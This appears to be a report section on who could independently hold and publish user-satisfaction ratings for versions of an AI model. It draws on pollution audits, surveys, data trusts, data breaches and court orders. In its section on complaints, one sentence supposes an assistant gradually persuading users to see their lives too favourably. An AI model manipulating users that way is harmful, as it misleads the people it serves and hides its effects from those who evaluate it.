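Since 1996, factories in Gujarat, India, with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

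Despite strict rules, many auditors in the scheme charged too little to have taken all the measurements. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and each could take on at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was around 24,000 rupees, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost about 40,000.

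In the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit terms for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

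In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, while the average stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also re-checked factories that were audited on the usual terms, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the legal limit for airborne dust and soot, but the re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors had also placed 73% of the factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where a factory passes without attracting attention. The re-checks found only 19% in that band.

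Across all the pollutants, the estimates were as follows.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual terms | New terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

The new terms removed about 80% of the false passes, but some false reporting continued. Auditors on the new terms still put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

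The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the new scheme with the same auditor's reports under the other terms. They could make this comparison because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once in the second year. The improvement therefore isn't explained by the new scheme's higher pay attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers also surveyed pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new terms. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

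### Which terms mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor with higher pay could still take a bribe. Re-checks alone would be weak if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, also suggests that paying for accuracy improved the reports further.

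Auditors in Gujarat needed certification, could serve one client for only a limited time and risked losing their licences, but they still passed about two thirds of the readings that should have failed. An AI company could offer all three safeguards without giving up much.

Two features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce in the panel. The regulator could fine a factory or cut off its electricity, but nobody can penalise an AI developer in a similar way over its users' life satisfaction. The colleges could also remeasure the same chimney, but a second survey firm can't go back and measure how satisfied someone was last month.

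The second firm could ask a fresh random sample of 200 people the same question, but their average would have to differ from that of the original 1,000 by about 0.3 to rule out chance. If the custodian had deleted the 50 lowest ratings, the average would have risen by only 0.2, so this check would usually miss it. It would be better to contact a fifth of everyone the custodian had invited and ask whether they replied and what they said. That group would include about ten of the people whose ratings the custodian had deleted. Some would have forgotten their exact answer, but most would probably remember giving a very low one.

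### Surveying users without the company

Researchers can also run a survey without being hired by the developer. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, including mentors and romantic partners. Government research agencies and a charitable foundation supported the work. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid each $4 for a survey of about ten minutes. Those payments come to roughly $4,500, so the answers are cheap, though staff and analysis cost more.

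The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). More intense use in general was associated with higher well-being. Because the researchers surveyed everyone only once, they can't tell whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people look for it.

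The survey also shows that whoever picks the question can affect the result. When Zhang and colleagues asked people for their one main reason for using the chatbots, 12% chose companionship, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. A company that wanted to play down companionship could truthfully publish only the 12% figure.

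The researchers offered another $20 to anyone who would share their chat histories, and 237 people did, about one in five. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that these donors had lower well-being than the other participants, had used the service for longer, were more often single and were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. Its table shows that people who used the chatbots more intensely were less likely to donate, but the text beside it says the opposite.

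The researchers adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who donates. The model included length of use, age, gender and relationship status but not well-being, so it could adjust for the donors' lower well-being only indirectly.

Answering one question is much less demanding than handing over private chats, so this problem should be milder for the panel. But even a modest tendency for less satisfied people to reply more often can shift the average. If a fifth of the people invited reply, and the odds of replying fall by 17% with each standard deviation increase in life satisfaction, the panel's average would be about 6.7 instead of 7.0. A comparison between two versions would still be valid if the tendency were the same for both.

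The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues had no sampling frame, because nobody outside Character.AI has a list of its users. They therefore couldn't say how the users they found on Prolific differ from the rest. They surveyed active users who had been on the service for more than a month, which leaves out anyone who tried it and gave up. Chat histories are good evidence that some respondents use the service, but for the other 894 the study relied on what they said about themselves.

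They also had no access to the company's records of changes to its chatbots, and those changes may have affected the conversations in the study. Without such records, the monthly panel would be nearly useless for comparing versions. Suppose the new version raises life satisfaction by 0.4, but 30% of the people in each group are wrong about which version they have. The measured difference falls to 0.16, below the 0.18 the panel needs to tell two versions apart.

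A survey organisation without a list of users can draw a random sample of the whole population and ask people which assistants they use. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has surveyed American adults about social media in this way. The company has no influence over who is invited, and people who have stopped using the product remain in the sample. But if one adult in ten uses the assistant, the researchers must question 10,000 people to find 1,000 users, and those users may still not know which version they have.

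### Collecting complaints instead of ratings

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing service that would need no sample. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience to the service, which would look for patterns across the reports and act when it found one. Their main model is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine proves little, but later analysis of many reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

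Such a service could catch harm that the panel would miss. Suppose a new version makes life worse for 2% of its users, too few to move the panel's average much. If a million people use it, that is 20,000 people, and even if only one in a hundred of them reports it, the service receives 200 similar complaints. The complaints could also be about something nobody had thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

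Complaints can't replace the ratings, because people report problems but not ordinary months. Two hundred complaints might mean that a version is worse than the last one, that more people use it, or that a newspaper has just mentioned the service. People can also submit false complaints in large numbers, as they sometimes do with online reviews. And someone whose assistant has gradually persuaded them to see their life too favourably won't see a reason to complain.

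Dai and colleagues also consider who should run the service. A developer knows when it changed the product and can fix a fault directly, but it can ignore or withhold what it learns. An outside body can put public or legal pressure on the company, but it knows little beyond what people report and can't change the product.

Funding is another problem for outside organisations. Many of these projects depend on foundation grants, and some stop. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues cite, no longer exists. An interruption would harm a monthly panel more than a single study, since much of the panel's value lies in comparing this year's versions with last year's.

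### Five tests of independence

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any body that claims to be independent: who pays it, who appoints it, whether it can publish its results, whether it has the full list of people to survey, and whether the organisation it measures can get rid of it.

| | Appointed by | Paid by | Results go to | List comes from | Can those it measures drop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
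| HCAHPS survey firm | Hospital, from approved firms | Hospital | CMS, which publishes scores | Hospital, under CMS's rules | Yes, for another approved firm |
| Gujarat auditor, usual terms | Factory | Factory | Regulator | Not needed | Yes |
| Gujarat auditor, new terms | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Regulator | Not needed | No |
| Character.AI researchers | Themselves | Research grants | The public | Prolific | No |

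Taking the developer's money needn't disqualify a custodian. Drug companies pay for their own trials, and it seems to matter more whether the payment can depend on the result. A developer could pay several years' costs into a fund that someone else manages, with the fee set in advance and high enough to do the work properly. A very low bid should worry people, as it should have in Gujarat.

Someone other than the developer should also appoint the custodian. If the custodian were drawn at random from a group of qualified organisations, none of them would gain much from a reputation for leniency. Some incentive to be lenient would remain, because there may be only three or four organisations able to run such a panel, and they would all know that they might have to work with the developer again on something else.

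The contract should give the custodian the right to publish the scores on a fixed date without the developer's approval, even if the developer has ended the project early. The developer could still see the report a few weeks beforehand to point out factual errors or details that might identify someone, as long as it couldn't use that time to block publication.

If the developer decides whether to renew a three-year contract, the custodian is secure in the first year but has a strong reason to please the developer in the third. A single longer term would avoid this, though each change of custodian could make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Earlier dismissal should require a listed fault, such as a data leak, and a decision by someone other than the developer.

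The researchers who studied Character.AI did well on all of these points but had no list of users. HCAHPS survey firms have lists of patients, but the hospitals they measure can replace them. Independence and lack of access probably go together, because an organisation that owes a company nothing usually can't make it hand anything over. Hospitals supply their lists because they lose money if they don't.

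Without a law or a large customer to apply that kind of pressure, an outside custodian would have to bargain for the AI developer's list of users. It should ask for everyone who used each version during the month, including those who stopped, and compare the total with any user numbers the company has published elsewhere. The developer will probably want something in return. The custodian could reasonably offer an early look at the report, but not a say in who gets the next contract, because that would bring back the arrangement under which Gujarat's auditors passed factories that were over the limit.

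## What would a data trust add?

A survey organisation might offer individual ratings in exchange for the developer's list of users, and the people who gave those ratings would have no say. In a data trust, trustees would represent these people, control the ratings and owe them a legal duty.

### The legal form and the looser name

In an ordinary trust, a grandmother might transfer money to trustees for her grandson's education. The trustees legally own the money, but a document called the trust deed limits how they may use it. The grandson, as the beneficiary, can sue them if they spend it on themselves.

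A data trust in the strict sense applies this arrangement to data. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), describes people pooling their data, or their legal rights over it, so they can negotiate together with anyone who wants to use it. Independent trustees with fiduciary duties oversee the trust.

Many people use "data trust" more loosely, for any independent body that looks after data on others' behalf. *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?* (van der Sloot and Keymolen, 2022) treats UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 British volunteers, as an early example. UK Biobank is a charity, so the people who run it must further its purpose, which is health research. They don't owe each volunteer the loyalty that the trustees owe the grandson.

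### What a fiduciary duty forbids

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first while doing a particular job. In an example from van der Sloot and Keymolen, a patient tells her doctor private things because she expects the doctor to use them for her benefit.

The duty can be very strict. In the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court still made him hold it for the child. Similarly, suppose the developer offers a trustee a paid seat on an advisory board while the trustees are deciding what data the developer may see. The trustee would normally have to refuse, even if the money wouldn't have changed their vote.

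A university that runs the monthly panel also has obligations, but its contract is with the developer, and the two can change it whenever both agree. An ethics committee checks that the risks are reasonable and that respondents know what they are agreeing to. It may review later changes to the study, but it doesn't negotiate on respondents' behalf.

Suppose that in the third year the developer offers the university a $2 million grant and asks for each respondent's ratings, age and country. If the consent form was broad enough, the university could accept and the committee could approve. Under a data trust, the trustees would have to ask whether the deal served the respondents, and they could count the grant in the deal's favour only if respondents benefited too. A respondent who thought the trustees had got this wrong could go to court.

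Some legal scholars want to place fiduciary duties directly on technology companies. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence object that a company's duty to its shareholders is incompatible with such a duty to the people whose data it holds.

### Trusts that users start themselves

In *Bottom-up data trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that the people the data describes should set up trusts themselves, instead of waiting for a company or government to do it. Lawrence later co-led a project on data trusts at the Global Partnership on AI. Its working group's statement, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, sets out how such a trust would work. Members agree the terms on which others may use their data and appoint expert trustees, who negotiate with whoever uses the data and act if someone breaks the terms. Trusts could offer different terms, so people could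 choose one that suited them.

Such a trust might be able to find out which version of the assistant each member used. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. A trust could make that request for each member who authorised it, and the reply might include the version. GPAI warns that it is not yet legally settled how people can delegate such rights to a trustee.

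Developers might also resist a thousand identical requests from a trust. EU governments want to let organisations treat requests as excessive if someone sends many similar ones solely to cause harm, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A trust might have to prove that this was not its aim.

The bottom-up approach fits a survey less well. People who start or join a trust are not a random sample of users, and they may worry about AI more than most. Dividing users among several trusts also reduces precision. If the panel's 1,000 respondents per version split evenly among four trusts that didn't share data, each trust would have 250 answers per version and could detect only gaps of about 0.35 or more between versions, instead of 0.18. The trusts could recover the precision by pooling their answers, but they would have to agree on the question and the terms of access, which would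 leave users less to choose between.

For the panel, it would make more sense to set up one trust and invite a random sample of people from the developer's list to join.

### A deed for the monthly panel

The trust deed would first have to name the beneficiaries. The respondents are the obvious choice, and there will be 24,000 of them after a year if the panel questions 2,000 new people a month. But most of the people who stand to gain from the findings are users who never answered a question, and their interests can conflict with those of the respondents. Van der Sloot and Keymolen ask whether fiduciaries should serve only the people in the data or society as well.

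Suppose twelve respondents in a small country report that they rely on the assistant much more since an update. Publishing this could warn other users there, but it might also identify the twelve. Trustees who served only the respondents would have reason to withhold the result. The trust's deed could make respondents the beneficiaries but state that the trust exists to find out how the assistant affects all its users. Trustees would then publish unless that would identify someone.

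The deed would also say who gets what.

| Who wants access | What they get | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | An immediate warning if a version scores more than 0.4 below the usual average; full version-level scores after it replaces that version | No individual ratings |
| Research body running the panel | Individual ratings under code numbers | It publishes every comparison once the delay is over |
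| Other researchers | Results of approved analyses | They take no copies of the ratings |
| Regulators | Whatever the law entitles them to, and a chance to check the published scores | The trust tells respondents, unless the law forbids it |

The trust might have five trustees. Respondents could elect two, a national statistical society could appoint two people who understand surveys, and those four could choose a lawyer as chair. The developer would appoint nobody. Each trustee would serve one six-year term. A court could remove a trustee, and so could the other four if they agreed that the trustee had committed a fault listed in the deed, such as taking an undisclosed payment.

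The developer would probably pay for the trust, since it has the most money and some reason to want credible scores. If the trust cost $500,000 a year, the developer could pay $3 million upfront to cover six years. A permanent endowment would need about $12.5 million if the trust could safely spend 4% of it each year. Charging the developer each time it received data would be worse, because the trustees would have a financial reason to approve its requests.

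A respondent should be able to leave at any time, but removing their answers could distort the results. If 1,000 people gave an average rating of 7.0, and 50 unhappy people with an average rating of 5 left and took their answers with them, the average would rise to 7.1. The deed could therefore require the trust to stop writing to people who leave and to destroy the key that connects their names to their codes, but allow it to keep their ratings. If the law entitles someone to have their rating deleted too, the trust could leave the published average as it was and report how many people had withdrawn.

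### What happened at UK Biobank

Withdrawal is also hard to honour once copies of the data have left the holder's systems, as UK Biobank has found. Until late 2024, approved researchers could download its data to their own systems. Some of them later posted files online by accident while sharing their analysis code, according to Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026). One file listed hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. It contained no names, but journalists found one volunteer's record using the person's month and year of birth and details of an operation. UK Biobank sent about 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025 to get such files taken down. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, said it knew of no case in which anyone had identified a participant from its data.

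In April 2026, UK Biobank found three advertisements for its data on Alibaba shopping sites in China. At least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, the technology minister Ian Murray said in his *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026). The data contained no names or contact details, and the seller's platform believed nobody had bought it. UK Biobank cut off the research institutions it had identified as the source, closed access for everyone else and reported itself to the data protection regulator.

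In June, UK Biobank began trying to recall the copies that legitimate researchers had already downloaded (Moran, 2026, *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*). Most researchers complied with the deletion request, but some remained barred because they had left participants' data in their private code repositories, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. More than 20,000 researchers had lost access. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in stages, with stricter vetting of researchers and closer monitoring of their activity.

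UK Biobank lost control of copies of its data even though it had no product to sell and vetted the people who used the data. Fiduciary duties might have given volunteers a clearer claim against the people in charge, but they couldn't have deleted the copies from other people's computers. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) concludes from this case that a custodian has to keep supervising researchers after giving them access, instead of relying mainly on checks beforehand. The deed above therefore doesn't let other researchers take copies.

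The closure also shows the risk of relying on a single custodian. If the panel's trust had to shut for seven months, nobody outside it could compare the versions released in that time, unless the research body kept its own access.

### Sidewalk Toronto and the pilots

The best-known proposal for a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned to build a district on Toronto's waterfront with sensors throughout its streets and buildings. After critics raised privacy concerns, it proposed a "civic data trust" in 2018 to approve and control the collection and use of data there. People then asked whether Google would influence who sat on the trust's board, and what use the trust would be if it did. These questions were still unanswered when Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

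Smaller projects have gone further, though few match the strict definition. GPAI's report includes a 2021 survey of 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects, or worked on related questions. The projects typically performed four or five of the six functions GPAI expects of a data trust. Many could pool data and set safeguards, but the trustee's role was hard to put into practice. The report's three case studies, Driver's Seat, Open Humans and MIDATA, belong to the broader category of "bottom-up" data stewardship.

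The survey is a few years old, and enthusiasts probably made up much of the sample. This makes its finding about trustees more significant, because a data trust without trustees is just an ordinary data-sharing project. The finding may also explain why pilots rarely become permanent trusts. A small project can build a database with a grant, but it then needs people who will accept personal legal responsibility for the data, and money to support them after the grant ends.

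### The European Union's attempt

The EU tried to create a market for trustworthy data intermediaries through its Data Governance Act of 2022. These intermediaries arrange for people or companies to share data with those who want to use it. They must notify a national authority and may not use the data for their own purposes. An intermediary that helps individuals exercise their rights must also act in their best interest, which is close to a fiduciary duty. The Act also covers "data altruism", in which people give data without payment for purposes such as research. A trust for self-ratings might fit either category, depending on how it operated.

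Few organisations seem to have registered as data intermediaries. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services* reports 27, compared with the 100 to 150 expected, but SealMetrics is a software vendor and this isn't an official count.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a simpler version of its rules into the Data Act. Intermediaries would no longer have to notify anyone. Registration would be voluntary, but only registered intermediaries could call themselves recognised in the Union, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. SealMetrics adds that intermediaries would no longer need to be separate legal entities.

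The campaign group EDRi argues in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that this would weaken the link between the label and any enforceable duty. A lighter regime might attract more intermediaries, but respondents would then have to read a trust's deed to learn what duties came with its label.

None of this was law by November 2026. In June, a draft report from two European Parliament committees contained its own new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). National governments agreed their position in October, and their text would also move the rules into the Data Act, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes. Negotiations will start once Parliament settles its position, and Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders hope to finish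 by the end of 2027. Until then the 2022 Act applies, and anyone drafting a deed should avoid relying on either version.

### Doubts about the model

Lawyers disagree about whether data can be held in trust, because a trust needs property and English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. The trustees could instead hold other things for the respondents, such as the start-up fund and rights under a contract with the developer. If that contract barred the developer from ever seeking individual ratings, the trustees could enforce the ban. This arrangement works best in countries with a tradition of trust law. GPAI notes that fiduciary duties differ between legal systems, so some countries would need further safeguards.

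Van der Sloot and Keymolen worry, more basically, that data trusts may lead organisations to process more data, because people share more freely when they trust whoever is in charge. Companies would therefore have an interest in founding trusts, promoting the convenient ones and getting allies onto their boards. Writing in 2022, the two researchers found no direct prohibition on anyone setting up a data trust, even under the GDPR, and suggested that a new legal framework should specify whether a company like Google may found one.

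The panel would create a sensitive collection that doesn't exist now, but a developer can collect the same ratings without a trust, so it is fairer to compare the trust with a developer that holds them alone. The deed could also limit the collection's growth by requiring fresh consent before the trust added other data, such as chat logs. It is harder to rule out the developer gaining control of the board. If the developer drafts the deed and picks the first trustees, the later rules on appointment may come too late to prevent this. The statistical society and a group of users should therefore agree the deed before the developer provides any money.

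Good trustees may also know little about surveys. If the research body asked them to approve removing the 50 lowest ratings as careless, trustees with experience of pensions or charities might well agree, since it sounds like routine data cleaning. The two statisticians on the board would help, but boards often defer to whoever prepared the papers. It would be safer for the deed to require the research body to set its exclusion rules in advance, as drug trials do, and to publish the average with and without the excluded ratings.

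### A trust would need a research body

Trustees who met four times a year could not draw samples, write reminders or analyse 2,000 answers a month. They would hire a research body to do that, so the trust would oversee the research body rather than take its place. They could appoint it for a fixed term and replace it without losing the earlier ratings. A university that ran the panel alone might let it lapse when the lead researcher retired or the grant ran out.

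For a study lasting one year, the trust would probably cost more than it was worth. A university could give respondents much of the same protection by promising in the consent form never to share individual ratings with the developer. The case for a trust is stronger if the panel runs for decades, because the developer will have many chances to ask for more data and the people who made the original promise will leave.

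Even then, the trustees would have to persuade the developer to supply its list of users. Members can authorise the trust to request their own records but nobody else's. A trust with 24,000 members therefore couldn't use their rights to find out who else had tried the assistant and stopped using it.

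## Which custodian best protects the people who answer?

A custodian that gets the developer's list of users will soon want their usage records too. With ratings alone, the monthly panel might show that users of a new version average 6.8, down from 7.0. Linking the ratings to usage records might show that the whole fall came from the tenth of users who talk to the assistant for hours a day, whose average had dropped by two points. The Center for Humane Technology says researchers may need a way to relate chat transcripts to demographics, health scores or loneliness.

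Joining ratings to conversation records also makes them far more revealing. A stolen file showing that somebody rated their life 3 is of little use. If it also shows that this person has talked to the assistant about divorce every night since March, it might be very useful to their spouse's lawyer. To compare versions of the assistant, a custodian needs to know only which version each person had, besides their rating. It could start with that and ask for more only when a particular question requires it.

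### Theft and reuse

No type of custodian is safe from theft or leaks, as UK Biobank found. In 2023 hackers got into the personal data of about 7 million customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. A thief gains more when one organisation keeps more data together. The developer already has the conversations, so someone who broke into its systems could get both the ratings and their context. A university's file of ratings and code numbers would be much less useful to a thief if the university kept names and e-mail addresses elsewhere.

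The custodians differ in what they might want to do with the ratings. A developer could train its model on them, or sell advertising aimed at people who had just reported a low mood. It might promise to do neither, but companies revise their promises. 23andMe had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007, according to *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. A university has no advertising to sell, though it may want to share the ratings with other researchers or please a donor. Trustees with a duty to respondents would have the strongest reason to refuse such uses. Whoever holds the ratings, the consent form and the contract should rule out training and advertising, and any later recipient should have to accept the same terms.

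### When the company changes hands

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Legal claims over a 2023 data breach were perhaps the biggest strain on its finances, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, an opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The company had about 13 million customers, and their genetic data was a large part of what it had to sell. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up and funded, won with a bid of $305 million.

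Since 2007 the company had warned in its privacy statement that a sale of the business might include personal information. It had also promised, in a summary in earlier versions, that it did not sell individual-level information without explicit consent. Neil Richards, the law professor who served as the court's privacy ombudsman, thought a typical customer was highly unlikely to have understood what they were agreeing to. He recommended that the company get each customer's express consent before transferring their data.

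Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June 2025 without requiring that consent. He reasoned that customers would be dealing with the same business under the same privacy policy, and that the buyer might walk away if it had to ask them all for consent. The parties could also reorganise the company under TTAM's ownership, instead of selling its assets, without anyone's consent. TTAM did have to submit to outside audits and let customers delete their data "in perpetuity", as White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* describes. California appealed but dropped the appeal in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025).

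Loeb & Loeb thought the ombudsman had gone too far. The firm argued that a buyer that keeps the old promises isn't obviously breaking them, and that there would have been no such proceeding if 23andMe had sold itself a year earlier. Even if that is fair to 23andMe, it isn't reassuring for the panel, because another company could buy an AI developer that was still solvent, and respondents might then get neither an ombudsman nor a hearing.

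Richards also wanted TTAM to promise never to use the data against customers' best interests. Walsh called the idea creative but said he couldn't impose it, because nobody had settled who would decide what the duty required, who could enforce it or which tribunal would hear disputes. A trust deed can settle all three questions in advance, which is much easier than settling them once creditors are waiting to be paid.

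Universities and trusts run out of money too. American bankruptcy law expressly allows a non-profit to sell property only in line with the ordinary laws on transfers. Walsh concluded that for-profit companies must generally obey those laws as well, so non-profit status gives respondents less extra legal protection than it seems. The contract should specify what happens to the ratings if the custodian closes, for example that they pass to a named successor on the same terms or are destroyed.

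Suing a custodian after a data breach may achieve little. In July 2026, Judge Walsh ruled that 23andMe's reorganisation plan prevents California from seeking damages from the company's successor over the 2023 breach, though the state can still seek other remedies (Insurance Journal, *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026).

### When a court wants the answers

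OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered it to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not those of large businesses and universities. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, but the court refused to reconsider.

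OpenAI and the news publishers suing it later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's general duty to save new logs stopped on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep most of the logs it had already saved, but allowed it to delete logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Someone in Ohio who deleted a conversation in June 2025 therefore couldn't be sure it was gone. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the saved logs.

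Courts have also made OpenAI hand over chat logs. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). He rejected the argument that handing them over would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). An order for another 88 million followed in March (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

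Lawyers suing a developer on the claim that its assistant harmed users would badly want those users' life-satisfaction ratings. The ratings are harder to obtain if someone else holds them, but a university can also receive a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence).

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with people who had taken part in the conflict in Northern Ireland, most of them former paramilitaries. The interviews were stored under codes, and only the project's director, Ed Moloney, and the college's librarian were to have access to the key. Before the project began, the librarian warned Moloney that he couldn't guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order, so Moloney's own contract promised interviewees protection "to the extent American law allows". Judge Lynch recounts in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2012) that the agreements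 interviewees signed left those words out and gave interviewees the power to release the material.

In 2011 the American government, acting for British investigators, demanded a college's research interviews that might bear on the abduction and killing of Jean McConville in 1972. The courts held that breaking a researcher's promise of confidentiality is not in itself a legal injury. A trial judge ordered the college to produce 85 interviews. *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (Torruella, 2013) explains that the appeals court read them, found that several had nothing to do with the case, and cut the order back. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, that left 11 interviews. The committee adds that state laws protecting journalists' sources don't generally cover academics.

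A murder inquiry is an unusually strong reason to override a promise, and few panel members will have confessed to anything. But the college had signed a promise it had reason to believe it couldn't always keep. By 2013 it also couldn't find the key to the codes for three of the seven interviewees whose tapes were still in dispute, according to its student newspaper, The Heights.

A Certificate of Confidentiality gives participants in American research stronger protection than a promise. It bars researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information about them, even in response to a subpoena, with limited exceptions, according to Teachers College, Columbia University. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health has had this protection automatically since October 2017 (NIH, 2017). Other researchers can apply for it, and anyone who receives a copy of the protected information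 must follow the same rules. Researchers should tell participants about the protection and its limits.

A university running the panel in the United States should apply for a Certificate of Confidentiality before it sends the first question. A developer might also be able to get one for a research project, but it probably wouldn't cover records the developer keeps in the ordinary course of business. A Certificate also wouldn't bind a foreign court dealing with a copy held abroad.

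Court orders have also informed the public, since the allegations about Meta's Project Mercury came out through a lawsuit. A custodian that publishes the average rating for every version of the assistant on a fixed date gives the public most of what it needs without exposing anyone's answers. It can also set a schedule in advance for destroying the key that connects names to codes, so that it no longer has the key to hand over. But it may have to keep the key once it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

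### When a mood rating is health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, which it defines as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. Answers to a depression questionnaire clearly qualify. A single life-satisfaction rating of 6 probably doesn't, since people can be dissatisfied with things other than their health, such as their job or landlord. Monthly ratings of low mood come closer to qualifying, especially alongside answers about sleep or conversations about medication.

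The EU's Court of Justice tends to read the definition of health data broadly. In 2024 it ruled that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines need no prescription. A custodian would be wise to treat all mood ratings as health data instead of judging each question separately. It would then need explicit consent, or a law that permits the research with suitable safeguards. If names are replaced with codes, the GDPR still applies to ratings held by anyone who can get the key linking codes to names. The same rules apply to a developer, a university and a trust.

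### Joining records without showing anyone everything

A custodian can link users' ratings to their use of the assistant without giving any one organisation all the information about a user. In the simplest arrangement, each user has a random code. The developer sends the codes and usage data, such as the assistant's version and minutes of use per day, to a secure computer system that neither the developer nor the survey body runs. The survey body sends the codes and ratings to the same system. Analysts join the two files there, and only aggregate results leave, such as the average rating of people who use the assistant for more than an hour a day.

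The developer never sees a rating, the survey body never sees how anyone uses the assistant, and the analysts see both but no names. The codes are the weak point because the developer has to know which account each one belongs to to label its file. If a file of ratings leaked, the developer could identify everyone in it.

If each user has two codes, the developer could not use the codes in a leaked file of ratings to identify people. The developer gives a data trust its list of users, with a first code for each. The trust adds a second code, passes the e-mail addresses and second codes to the survey body, and keeps the table that matches first codes to second codes. When the ratings are to be linked to records of use, the trust sends only that table to the secure setting. The trust would know who was on the list but would have no ratings or records of use.

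The developer should send use data for everyone on the list, because it could work out who had answered if it were asked for 1,000 particular people. The file will then include people who never agreed to take part, so it should contain as little as possible, and the secure setting can delete the records of those who didn't answer after the join. The analysts shouldn't release individual rows, because the developer could identify a person by looking up who used the assistant for, say, 412 minutes on 3 March.

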